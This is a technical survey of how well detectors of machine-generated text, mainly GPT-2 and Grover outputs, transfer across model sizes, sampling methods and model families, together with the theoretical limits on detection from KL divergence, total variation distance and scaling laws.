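Training a detector on text from a different model size accounts for most of the drop in accuracy when the sizes are far apart, but almost none of it between the two largest models. A detector trained on the 774M model's text scores 95.7% on the 1.5B model's text. That is 0.3 points below a detector trained on the 1.5B model's own text, a difference that could easily be chance. So someone who had updated their detector in August would have lost very little accuracy by not retraining it in November, at least with this sampling method.

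The 3.3-point drop in accuracy is not small for a nearly perfect detector, and the error rate shows this more clearly. In matched tests on nucleus samples, the error rate rises from 0.7% on the 124M model to 1.5%, 2.1% and then 4.0% on the 1.5B model. In a test of 10,000 texts, that is an increase from 70 mistakes to 400. The choice of test texts cannot explain a difference of this size. Luck in training might explain some of it, but the matrix has only one figure for each pairing, so it does not show how much the results would change with a second training run.

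Matched accuracy also depends on the detector. On top-k text, the word-count detector lost 4.1 percentage points between the smallest and the largest generator, while RoBERTa lost 0.8, from 99.9% to 99.1%. At temperature 1, word counts lost 11 points between the 124M and 774M models, while RoBERTa lost one, from 99.2% to 98.2%. Most of the decline that Clark and colleagues measured in May was therefore due to the weakness of word counts, which missed differences that were still present in the larger models' text.

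### Why training on a large model carries over to small ones

Detectors transfer much better from a larger model's text to a smaller model's than the other way around. The detector trained on 1.5B output scores 96.9% on the 124M model's text, slightly higher than on the 1.5B text itself, while the detector trained on 124M output scores 79.3% on the 1.5B model's text. OpenAI found the same pattern with the smaller, 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa.

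A plausible explanation is that larger GPT-2 models make fewer kinds of mistakes, and that smaller models make those same mistakes along with others. A classifier trained on 124M output would then learn to rely on obvious faults, such as repetition or broken grammar, that the 1.5B model mostly avoids. One trained on 1.5B output would have to learn subtler signs, which also appear in the 124M model's text. No experiment in the release tested this directly.

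The detector trained on 1.5B output is more robust, but its error rate on the 124M model's text is 3.1%, compared with 0.7% for the detector trained on the 124M model's own output. Training on the largest available generator is a good choice when the source is unknown, but it does not give the lowest error rate for every source.

Mireshghallah and colleagues found the reverse for zero-shot detectors, where the smallest GPT-2 was the best all-round scorer. The findings are compatible because a zero-shot detector uses its scoring model only to compute probabilities, while a fine-tuned classifier learns from the generator's samples, and a small model's samples contain flaws that larger models do not share.

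Later work on chatbots suggests that model size is only one of several factors in whether a detector transfers. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) reports that detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar, two families of open models, do poorly on text from Meta's Llama, while transfer between the other models it covers is more stable. It links the failure to style, as Qwen and Solar have similar linguistic profiles and Llama's differs. How much models differ in their use of past-tense verbs and the pronoun "it" partly predicts how well a detector transfers. The kind of text mattered even more than the generator. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts scored as low as 57% on news.

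Text from an unfamiliar generator can also be easier to detect than text from the generator a detector was trained on. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) found that detectors trained on ChatGPT's text could catch text from ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot, more reliably than ChatGPT's own. The bottom row of the GPT-2 matrix shows a mild form of this effect. The four GPT-2 models share their training data and basic design, so their styles should be unusually close. This makes the 16.7-point gap between the smallest and the largest more striking than the same gap would be between two unrelated models.

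### Sampling mismatch can do more damage than size

With nucleus samples, accuracy is still 79% at the worst mismatch in model size. A mismatch in sampling method can lower accuracy to 50% even when the generator is the same. OpenAI's detectors trained on top-k output score between 50% and 53% on temperature-1 text for every combination of sizes.

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) ran an independent version of this test on the 774M model in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*. They fine-tuned BERT on 250,000 generated and 250,000 human texts for each sampling method, with p fixed at 0.96 for nucleus sampling. The table compares their accuracies, in percent, with OpenAI's for the same generator. "T1" means temperature 1.

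| Trained on | RoBERTa: T1 | RoBERTa: top-k | RoBERTa: nucleus | BERT: T1 | BERT: top-k | BERT: nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 98.2 | 81.1 | 87.4 | 81.7 | 47.8 | 63.7 |
| Top-k | 50.6 | 99.3 | 77.8 | 43.8 | 90.1 | 57.1 |
| Nucleus | 96.1 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 81.3 |

The BERT figures are lower throughout, partly because the texts are shorter, at 192 tokens, but the pattern is much the same. Detectors trained on top-k samples are excellent on top-k text but useless on temperature-1 text. Detectors trained on nucleus samples can handle text from all three sampling methods.

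The earlier arithmetic also applies to OpenAI's top-k detector. To reach 99.3% accuracy on top-k text, it must have labelled at least 98.6% of the human texts correctly. With 50.6% accuracy on temperature-1 text, it must have caught fewer than 3% of the machine texts and labelled nearly everything as human.

As with the failure of probability thresholds, the cause is probably that top-k text and temperature-1 text deviate from human writing in opposite directions. Ippolito and colleagues found that the 500 most common first tokens accounted for about 80% of top-k texts, while it took at least 1,100 to cover the same share of human texts or of texts from either of the other two methods. A detector can therefore do very well on top-k text by treating a shortage of rare words as a sign of machine generation, but temperature-1 text has no such shortage.

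A badly placed threshold could account for some of these failures. In one matched test on top-k text, Ippolito and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.99 but an accuracy of only 88%, so a different threshold would have corrected many of the errors. But a bad threshold cannot fully explain an accuracy of 43.8% on a balanced test, which means that at that threshold the detector flagged human texts more often than machine texts, by about 12 percentage points.

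The reason nucleus samples work so well for training is less certain. Ippolito and colleagues call nucleus sampling a compromise between the other two methods. OpenAI also varied p from 0.8 to 1.0, and nucleus sampling at p = 1.0 is the same as temperature-1 sampling, so its training set already mixed mild and stronger truncation. The detector trained on nucleus samples from the 1.5B model scored between 94.4% and 97.1% on all twelve test sets, which makes it the safest choice for someone who knows neither the model size nor the sampling method.

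The effect of the sampling method also depends on the generator's size. The detector trained on temperature-1 output from the 774M model scores 98.5% on top-k text from the 124M model but only 66.2% on top-k text from the 1.5B model. A small generator probably makes enough other mistakes for its text to be detectable whatever the sampling method. A better generator makes fewer of them, so detection depends more on traces of the sampling method, and a detector trained on a different method may have learned the wrong ones.

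### The same test on a newer model

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale with Llama-3.2-3B, a model from Meta with about 3 billion parameters. They took 2,000 human texts from eleven domains, generated a counterpart to each with 37 different sampling settings, and fine-tuned the smaller version of RoBERTa. One group of settings used a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already occurred in the text. The accuracies below, in percent, are averages over the settings in each group:

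| Trained on | Temperature below 1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature above 1 | Repetition penalty | Top-k | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 1 | 95 | 79 | 63 | 68 | 91 | 94 |
| Temperature 1 | 88 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 87 |
| Temperature above 1 | 52 | 61 | 95 | 88 | 54 | 52 |
| Top-k | 95 | 89 | 68 | 76 | 95 | 95 |
| Nucleus | 93 | 77 | 61 | 65 | 89 | 93 |
| Mixture of all | 96 | 95 | 98 | 98 | 95 | 96 |

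In the Llama test, detectors still did worse when the sampling method for the training text did not match that of the test text, but the failures differed from those with GPT-2. Detectors trained on top-k samples scored 89% on temperature-1 text, where OpenAI's scored about 50%. Those trained on nucleus samples did worse than OpenAI's, scoring 77% on temperature-1 text. The settings explain at least part of this, since k went up to 1,000, which removes very little of the probability, and p went down to 0.3, which removes most of it. OpenAI's good results with nucleus samples therefore seem to depend on its mild truncation, so training on nucleus samples is not a safe general rule. The best single choice for training was temperature 1, and those detectors never scored below 87%.

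The detectors trained on a mixture reached at least 95% accuracy on every individual setting. But when Dubois and colleagues replaced the human test texts, which were BBC News articles, with news articles from another source, average accuracy fell to 72%. The detectors had apparently learned the features of the human texts in their training set more than those of human writing in general. The choice of human texts may also help explain why top-k detectors did so much better here than in 2019. That year, OpenAI and Ippolito and colleagues compared GPT-2's output with the kind of web page it was trained on, so detectors had little to use except traces of the model and its sampling. Human texts that differ from the machine texts in other ways give detectors easier clues.

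Zero-shot detectors aren't trained on labelled texts, but they are just as sensitive to the sampling method. With the Llama models as scorers, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.97 on nucleus samples with p = 0.9 and 0.02 on samples at temperature 1.1. At that temperature it separated human and machine texts almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order, which a second threshold for texts that are too surprising would fix. A slight repetition penalty caused a worse problem for Fast-DetectGPT, whose AUC fell to 0.44. The scores of human and machine texts overlapped, so no threshold would help. However, these settings also make the text stranger. At temperature 1.1, the machine texts had an average perplexity of 612, compared with 14 for the human texts, and higher temperatures produced nonsense that a reader would notice.

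Detection also gets worse at more realistic sampling settings. Binoculars' AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 as the k in top-k sampling rose from 10 to 1,000, which brings the output close to ordinary temperature-1 sampling. This supports the suspicion that zero-shot detectors' high scores depend on test samples being generated with some truncation.

### What else improved the detector

OpenAI found that training on a mix of samples from different sampling methods raised accuracy, including on text from methods missing from the training set and from the version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Ippolito and colleagues found a less clear benefit. Their detector trained on equal parts of all three methods scored 88.7% on top-k text, 74.2% on nucleus text and 72.2% on text sampled at temperature 1. It did almost 10 points better on top-k text than a detector trained only on nucleus samples, but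 6 to 7 points worse on the other two.

Training on texts of random length made the detector more reliable, mostly on short inputs. OpenAI's script can cut training texts to lengths of 10 tokens or more. Word dropout brought a smaller gain. It replaces some training tokens with an unknown-word marker, which presumably stops the detector from relying too heavily on a few telltale words. Running the detector on several sections of a long text and combining the results gave a similar improvement.

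The choice of starting model also mattered. When OpenAI fine-tuned both as detectors, RoBERTa consistently beat a GPT-2 with the same number of parameters. This partly contradicts the argument, made for the news generator Grover, that the best detector of a model's text is the model itself. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the difference to RoBERTa's use of context on both sides of a word. They also say that the two models have different tokenizers, but Liu and colleagues, who developed RoBERTa, describe adopting GPT-2's method of splitting text, with a vocabulary of about the same size, so different tokens are unlikely to explain RoBERTa's advantage.

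RoBERTa has remained a strong starting point for fine-tuned detectors. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) compares many kinds of detector by training them on one collection of texts and testing them on another. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept an AUC of 0.966 in the direction that was harder for the simpler methods, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell to 0.634.

OpenAI combined several of these lessons in the detector it released, which was trained on a mixture of temperature-1 and nucleus samples from the 1.5B model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector*. The detector was about 95% accurate on that model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for use on its own. In the model card, Hugging Face staff strongly advise against using the detector to accuse students of submitting ChatGPT's work.

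### OpenAI's forecast for larger models

In its November announcement, OpenAI wrote that larger models' output is harder to classify and that it expected this trend to continue as models grew. The matched results are consistent with the trend, since accuracy fell at every step from 124M to 1.5B on both top-k and nucleus samples.

These results are a weak basis for a forecast, though. They cover four models from one family, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI tested nothing larger. The detector also stayed the same while the generators grew to more than four times its size, so the results don't show how much accuracy a larger detector would recover.

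Even if the trend continues, four data points are weak evidence of how fast. On nucleus samples, the matched error rate grew by a factor of about 1.6 for each doubling of the parameter count. If that rate held, the error rate would reach nearly 50% for a model with 55 billion parameters, and this kind of detector would be guessing. But accuracy also fell by an average of 0.9 percentage points per doubling, and if it kept falling by that amount, the detector would still be 91% accurate on the same model. The first projection fits the two middle sizes somewhat better, but by less than a percentage point, which is a weak reason to choose between such different predictions.

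## Why larger models leave less to detect

There is also a theoretical reason to expect text from larger models to be harder to detect. Larger models predict human text better, and the better a model predicts human text, the less evidence its own output contains that a machine wrote it. This argument applies to the best possible detector, and real detectors perform far worse than that.

### Prediction loss and KL divergence

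A model's prediction loss is its average surprise at the next token of human text, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of human writing could not know whether the next word will be "cup" or "mug". This part is the entropy of human text. The rest is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the model's distribution Q lies from the human distribution P:

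loss = entropy of P + KL(P‖Q)

KL(P‖Q) = average of ln(P / Q) over human text

In the coffee example, the human writers' choices have an entropy of 1.396 nats per token, and the model's loss on those choices is 1.419. The KL divergence is the difference, 0.023 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

No one knows the exact entropy of real text, so a model's loss is not enough to calculate its KL divergence. But the entropy is the same for every model, so it cancels out when two models are compared on the same text. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) show in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* that the logarithm of the ratio of two perplexities equals the difference between the two KL divergences. GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell from 37.50 at 124M to 17.48 at 1.5B, so its KL divergence fell by ln(37.50 /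 17.48), or 0.76 nats per word.

### Stein's lemma

Varshney and colleagues treat detection as a hypothesis test. The detector sees n tokens and must decide whether they came from P or Q. If the false positive rate stays fixed, a result known as Stein's lemma gives the share of machine texts that the best detector misses:

share missed ≈ e^(−n × KL)

If human text has an entropy of H per token, there are about e^(nH) typical human texts of n tokens, and a detector with a low false positive rate must classify nearly all of them as human. The model's loss on human text is H + KL per token, so it generates any one of these texts with a probability of about e^(−n(H + KL)). Multiplying this probability by the number of texts gives about e^(−n × KL), the chance that the model writes something that passes for typical human text.

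If the KL divergence is 0.023 nats per token, as in the coffee example, the best detector would miss about 10% of machine texts after 100 tokens and 1% after 200. Halving the divergence doubles the length needed for the same miss rate. Larger models are harder to detect because they have a lower loss, so each token of their text contains less evidence.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The detector knows both P and Q exactly.
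- The generator samples at temperature 1, so that its text really follows Q.
- The tokens are independent, or at least the text is stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that the statistics do not change between the start of a text and its end. Ergodic means that one sufficiently long text shows the full variety of the language.
- The text is long, because the approximation ignores everything that changes more slowly than an exponential.

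Varshney and colleagues accept stationarity and ergodicity as convenient assumptions that are "not quite correct" for language. The assumption that the detector knows P causes the most trouble in practice.

### An example with a scaling law

How fast the KL divergence falls with size is an empirical question. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their losses:

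loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the entropy of text. The second term is the extra loss from a model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. Together, these two terms estimate the KL divergence.

The table below uses only the size term, as if every model had unlimited training data. It is only illustrative because Hoffmann and colleagues did not fit their formula to GPT-2, which was trained on different text.

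| Generator | Size term, original fit (nats per token) | Size term, corrected fit | Text needed for the same miss rate (original fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| 355M | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| 774M | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.9 |
| 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.3 |

An ideal detector would need about 2.3 times as much text to catch the 1.5B model as reliably as the 124M model. Each tenfold growth in parameters multiplies the required length by 10^0.34, or about 2.2.

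The corrected column comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the published formula. Their size term, 482.01 / N^0.3478, is almost the same as the original in this range. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) also finds an exponent of about 0.35. How parameters are counted doesn't seem to matter much either, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the main results hold under three counting methods.

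The correction has a larger effect on the training-data term, which the table leaves out. All four GPT-2 models were trained on the same data, so this term adds roughly the same amount to each model's total and brings the totals proportionally closer. Assuming 10 billion training tokens for illustration, the corrected fit adds 0.46 nats per token. The totals are then 1.20 for the 124M model and 0.77 for the 1.5B model, so detecting the 1.5B model's output takes only about 1.6 times as much text.

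GPT-2's sizes lie well inside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues covered, but using the formula for much larger models is riskier. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of scaling data, including the reconstructed one, and looked for alternative curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's curve. At far larger scales, the curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

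### The best possible accuracy at a given length

Stein's lemma describes how fast errors fall as texts get longer. For texts of a given length, the total variation distance (TV) determines the best accuracy any detector can reach. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the coffee example, that event is "the next word is 'piano' or 'whereas'". It has a probability of 10% under the model and 5% among human writers, so TV is 0.05. The best detector for a single word flags these two words. It catches 10% of machine words and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, for an accuracy of 52.5%.

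In general, on an evenly split test set:

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

This follows from Le Cam's lemma, which *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) takes as its starting point. Under the lemma, the false positive rate and the share of machine texts missed add up to at least 1 − TV, and the best detector reaches that minimum.

The formula also gives a lower limit on the TV distance from a detector's accuracy. An accuracy of 96.0% on nucleus samples from the 1.5B model means the distance is at least 0.92 for texts of that length, and 99.3% for the 124M model means it is at least 0.986. Because these are only lower limits, they don't prove that the distance is smaller for the larger model. A better detector might show that it exceeds 0.99 for both.

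### Words that top-k sampling never picks

The argument from prediction loss does not apply to truncated sampling. If truncation prevents the generator from ever picking a word that people use, Q is zero for that word, so ln(P / Q) and the KL divergence are both infinite.

In the coffee example with k = 3, the model never picks "sink", "piano" or "whereas", while human writers pick one of them 15% of the time. A detector can therefore label a text as human if it contains an excluded word and as machine-generated otherwise. Its only errors are human texts with no excluded words, which make up 0.85²⁰, or 3.9%, of human texts over 20 such choices. Its accuracy is therefore 98%. For the same 20 choices sampled at temperature 1, no detector could exceed 74%. That limit comes from Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence for the whole text.

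OpenAI's top-k samples used k = 40, which excludes far less of what people write. Even so, if only 2% of human tokens fell outside the generator's top 40, about one in 30,000 human texts of 510 tokens would contain no such tokens. Checking for them directly would require the generator's ranking of tokens at every position. RoBERTa and the word-count detector don't have that ranking, but they can learn the cutoff's average effects, such as the shortage of names.

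Detection accuracy on top-k text probably fell so little as GPT-2 grew because the sampling excludes every token outside the model's top 40, whatever the model's size. A larger model should include the human choice in its top 40 more often, but this only reduces the number of gaps a detector can find.

### Measuring the gap with MAUVE

An infinite KL divergence is useless for comparing models. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure that avoids this problem and covers two kinds of error: producing text that people would hardly ever write, and failing to produce text that people do write. Truncation reduces the first error and increases the second.

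The method uses a language model, GPT-2 774M in the main experiments, to turn each human and machine text into a list of numbers. It then sorts the lists into clusters and counts the human and machine texts in each, which gives two distributions. The method compares each distribution with mixtures of the two instead of comparing them directly. Because every mixture includes some human text, the comparison still works when a cluster contains only human texts. Varying the proportions of the mixture traces a curve. The area under it is the MAUVE score, which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 only when the distributions are identical.

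Pillutla and colleagues had all four GPT-2 sizes continue the first 35 tokens of WebText documents, with 5,000 continuations in each setting. Larger models generally scored closer to human text, and nucleus sampling scored closer than sampling from the full distribution. These scores are more direct evidence than a detector's accuracy because they do not depend on how well someone trained a classifier. But they are coarse, because sorting texts into clusters discards most of their detail. Two generators with similar scores could still differ in ways that a good detector would catch.

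### The impossibility argument

The sharpest conclusion from this kind of theory is that detection will eventually fail. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on the AUC of any detector:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At any threshold, the share of machine texts a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, and that share can't exceed 100%. The formula is the area under the highest ROC curve that obeys both limits. With a TV of 0.5, the AUC can't exceed 0.875, and with 0.2 it can't exceed 0.68. Catching 90% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

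Sadasivan and colleagues turn this limit into a forecast by assuming that more advanced models have a smaller TV from human text. They support this assumption with two experiments. In the first, they trained small neural networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and TV fell as the networks grew. In the second, they divided the vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with its group's label, and estimated the TV between label sequences from WebText and from GPT-2. The estimate fell with model size at every sequence length.

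The second experiment is weak evidence about the true distance because it merges thousands of tokens under one label. Merging can hide differences but can't create any, so apart from sampling noise the estimates are lower limits on the distance. As with accuracy, a falling lower limit does not show that the distance itself is falling. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector had already shown that the distance is still very large for 510-token texts from the biggest GPT-2.

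Chakraborty and colleagues object that the limit applies to one text of a fixed length. If a detector can examine n independent texts from the same source, the TV between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. With a TV of 0.1 for a single text, the AUC can't exceed about 0.6, but enough texts will bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The number of texts required grows as 1/TV², so halving the TV quadruples the number. More are needed when texts from one source resemble each other, as sentences on the same topic do.

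The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ over how much text a user is likely to have. A social media company may have hundreds of posts from a suspicious account, while a teacher may have one essay. Earlier essays by the same student help only if they came from the same source, which is often in doubt. More text can help unless TV is exactly zero. Solaiman and colleagues also describe this limiting case, in which generated text follows the true distribution of human writing and methods that examine only the text fail.

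For base models and essay-length texts, that limit seems remote. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a TV below 0.2 for a 510-token text only if the KL divergence is below 0.00016 nats per token. The size term for the 1.5B model is about 2,000 times as large. Extrapolating the original formula to a trillion parameters is very uncertain, but it gives 0.034 nats per token, still about 200 times too large. TV could in principle be small at a higher KL divergence, because a few very improbable words can account for most of the divergence. But the fall in loss with size does not by itself imply that long texts become undetectable.

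### Longer texts as a test of the theory

Experiments support the direction the theory predicts, with detection improving as text gets longer. Clark and colleagues report that OpenAI's word-count detector is about 15 points less accurate on 500-character passages than on full documents. Solaiman and colleagues found that their RoBERTa detector passes 90% accuracy at about 100 tokens, or 70 English words. Chakraborty and colleagues tested OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors and another detector, ZeroGPT, on news and Wikipedia passages. AUCs rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered performance by about 15 points, but longer passages still helped.

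Two other experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues probably overstate the benefit of more text. In one, the estimated AUC of the best possible detector rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. That estimate used only 500 human and 500 machine passages per dataset. Most six-word sequences occur just once in a collection of that size, so two samples from the same author would also look very different. In the other experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. If its scores followed normal distributions of equal spread, adding two independent scores would raise the AUC to only about 0.81. The researchers also retrained the classifier on pairs, which may account for some of the remaining gain.

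Errors fall much more slowly with text length than the theory predicts. If RoBERTa's error rate fell exponentially from 10% at 100 tokens, it would be below 0.001% at 510 tokens, but it is 4% on nucleus samples from the 1.5B model.

At temperature 1, RoBERTa mislabels 1.8% of texts in the matched test on the 774M model. To match that rate in 510 tokens, an ideal detector would need only 0.008 nats of evidence per token, about a fiftieth of the 0.39 in the table. With the full 0.39, it would make practically no errors on texts of this length. Larger GPT-2 models probably do leave less evidence, but the detectors in OpenAI's tests used only a small part of it, so their errors don't show that there was too little to detect.

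Longer texts help zero-shot detectors for a related reason. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove, without assuming that language is stationary, that a model's average surprise at its own text approaches its average entropy as the text gets longer. Chance differences between actual and expected surprise therefore average out over a long text, which makes the scores from Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars more reliable.

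### Errors that accumulate during generation

Prediction loss measures how well a model continues human text, but when a model generates, it continues its own text, and one odd word can lead to another. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this effect in four families of models with between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters. They compared the average log-probability each model assigns to its own temperature-1 text with the average it assigns to human text. A probability threshold uses this same difference to detect temperature-1 samples.

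The models assigned lower probability to their own text than to human text, and the difference grew through a passage. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the difference barely shrank with model size. It fell roughly as N^−0.05, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger had a difference only 11% smaller. The size term in the loss formula falls by 54% for the same increase in size. On computer code, the difference shrank faster, roughly as N^−0.3.

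Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words are the cause. Some words and ideas appear only once in a model's training data, however large that data is. When the model generates one of these, it has little basis for predicting what comes next. Ordinary prose contains so many rare items that more training data reduces the problem very slowly, whereas code contains fewer.

For base models sampled at temperature 1, this signal should therefore last much longer than the loss formula suggests. OpenAI's 2019 results fit this only partly, because probability thresholds became less accurate on temperature-1 text as GPT-2 grew. Truncated sampling also removes or reverses the signal.

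### The unknown human distribution

The ideal detector divides a text's probability under P, the distribution of human writing, by its probability under Q, the generator's distribution. Anyone with the generator and its prompt can calculate the probability under Q, but no one knows P. Anyone who did could sample from it to produce machine text that no detector could distinguish from human writing. Without P, real detectors rely on labelled examples or on the probabilities a language model assigns to the text.

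A better language model should be a useful stand-in for the distribution of human text. If two models learned from the same data, the larger one is usually closer to human text, so a passage to which the smaller model assigns a much higher probability than the larger one does was probably generated by the smaller model. The best available model has no better model to compare its text with. This may be another reason why the largest model of its time is the hardest to detect, whatever its parameter count.

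Human writing is also a mixture of many distributions. WebText contains text by many thousands of writers, such as news, forum posts and recipes, but each document usually has one author and one subject. This breaks the assumption of ergodicity, because a longer essay by one student provides more evidence of how that student writes but none of how other people write. If a detector mistakes someone's style for a machine's, another thousand words in the same style won't correct the error. This may be why real error rates level off while the theoretical ones keep falling. A false positive rate of 1% for human text as a whole can also hide a much higher rate for some writers.

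Machine-generated text is no more uniform than human text. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that researchers have no consistent definition of it, and that detectors usually target only model output from the most common and direct prompts. Each new prompt changes Q, as do human editing and post-training, which no longer aims to lower the loss on human text.

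P can change too. Geng and Poibeau cite evidence that people are picking up words from language models in both speech and writing. They expect this to narrow the gap between human and machine text further, but not to close it completely. Human writing would then become harder to tell from a model's output even if the model stayed the same.

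## Tests of the size effect in other model families

OpenAI tested one family of generators and did not increase the size of its detectors with that of the generators. Two other groups tested the effect of size in 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2, and larger comparisons followed in 2023. In most of these studies, text from larger models was harder to detect. The results conflict on how well a detector trained on text from a smaller model works on text from a larger one, and in some studies, changing the model family reduces accuracy far more than changing the model size.

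### Grover and the size of the detector

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a generator of news articles. Grover has the same design as GPT-2 and comes in three of the same sizes, but it was trained on 120 GB of news. For each size, the researchers trained detectors on 5,000 generated and 5,000 human articles and tested them on 8,000 other articles, so every accuracy below (in percent) is a matched result. They used nucleus sampling and tried six values of p between 0.9 and 1.0. The table reports accuracy at the value of p that made detection hardest for each pairing of generator and detector in a preliminary check.

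| Detector | Detector's parameters | 124M generator | 355M generator | 1.5B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5B | 99.8 | 98.7 | 91.6 |
| Grover | 355M | 98.7 | 91.0 | 79.5 |
| BERT | 340M | 93.7 | 78.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 88.0 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| Grover | 124M | 90.0 | 79.4 | 71.3 |
| BERT | 110M | 82.0 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 81.8 | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| FastText (words and short phrases) | 11M | 70.0 | 65.4 | 63.8 |

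Accuracy falls along every row as the generator gets larger, by 6 points for FastText and by 26 for the larger BERT. This shows the size effect in a second model family, with eight different detectors.

Increasing the detector's size has the opposite effect from increasing the generator's. On text from the 1.5B generator, the Grover detectors' accuracy rises from 71.3% to 91.6% as they grow. When detector and generator grow together, accuracy stays between 90% and 92%, so at these sizes a large enough detector offsets the growth of the generator. OpenAI's transfer matrix could not show this because all its detectors had the same number of parameters.

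But this only worked for Grover. When the detector and generator both grew from the smallest size to the middle one, BERT lost 3 points and GPT-2 lost almost 5. The Grover detectors had an unusual advantage because Zellers and colleagues started each one from a copy of the generator saved after 700,000 of its 800,000 training steps. Someone trying to detect text from an unknown or proprietary model has no such copy. More recent evidence also suggests that a bigger detector helps only a little. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) describes fine-tuning 16 open language models to detect text from their own families. The largest model in each family was the most accurate, but only by a modest margin.

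The matched accuracies fall much more steeply here than in OpenAI's tests, where RoBERTa lost 3.3 points on nucleus samples between the smallest and largest GPT-2. One likely reason is the amount of training text. OpenAI had published 250,000 samples per model and sampling method, while the Grover detectors were trained on 5,000. With more examples, accuracy on the largest Grover rose from 92% to as much as 98%. The size effect in the table may therefore arise partly because a detector needs more examples to learn the signs of a larger model's text, which is a smaller problem than the signs being absent.

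Zellers and colleagues also tested transfer when a detector's builder has only a handful of articles from the 1.5B model. Training on those alone gave about 50% accuracy. Adding articles from the 355M model raised it to around 78%, still some 14 points below the accuracy from training on 5,000 articles from the 1.5B model. Transfer between model families worked better, with a Grover detector trained only on Grover's articles recognising 96% of news articles by the 1.5B GPT-2 as generated. This is possibly because GPT-2 is worse at news. The two smaller GPT-2 models have perplexities on news articles more than 5 points above those of the Grover models of the same size.

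### A change of training data and a change of size

*Real or Fake?* (Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues, 2019), the Facebook AI Research paper that OpenAI cited on transfer, varied the generator's training data as well as its size. Each passage was 160 tokens long. Detection was hard because a generator had replaced only 20 or 40 tokens at one end of each machine-written example, using top-k sampling with k = 10. The three accuracies below are all for news passages and the same type of detector, which had 203 million parameters.

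| Generators behind the training examples | Generator of the test passages | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 203M, trained on news | 203M, trained on news | 88.4 |
| 203M, trained on novels | 203M, trained on news | 63.5 |
| 203M, trained on news, novels and Wikipedia | 1.4B, trained on news | 65.4 |

Changing the training data from novels to news lowered the detection score by about 25 points. Making the generator seven times larger lowered it by about 23, from the 88.5% that the detector in the last row had scored on the smaller news generator. A detector with 355 million parameters did better on the smaller generator, at 94.1%, but fell to 64.7% on the larger one. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that their detectors are robust to changes in the generator's design but sensitive to its training data, yet in their figures a sevenfold increase in size lowered scores almost as much as a change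 of data.

Neither drop can be attributed to a single cause. In the second row, the human examples changed from novels to news along with the generator, so the human writing was also unlike the detector's training data. For the third row, no one trained a detector on the 1.4B model's output, so it is unclear how much doing so would have reduced the drop.

Another of their comparisons separates parameter count from quality. They trained two generators on Wikipedia articles, one with 45 million parameters and an older design with 176 million. The smaller one predicted the articles slightly better (a perplexity of 33.5 against 35.4) and was harder to detect (87.9% detection accuracy against 92.9%). This fits the theory that the better a model predicts human text, the harder its output is to detect.

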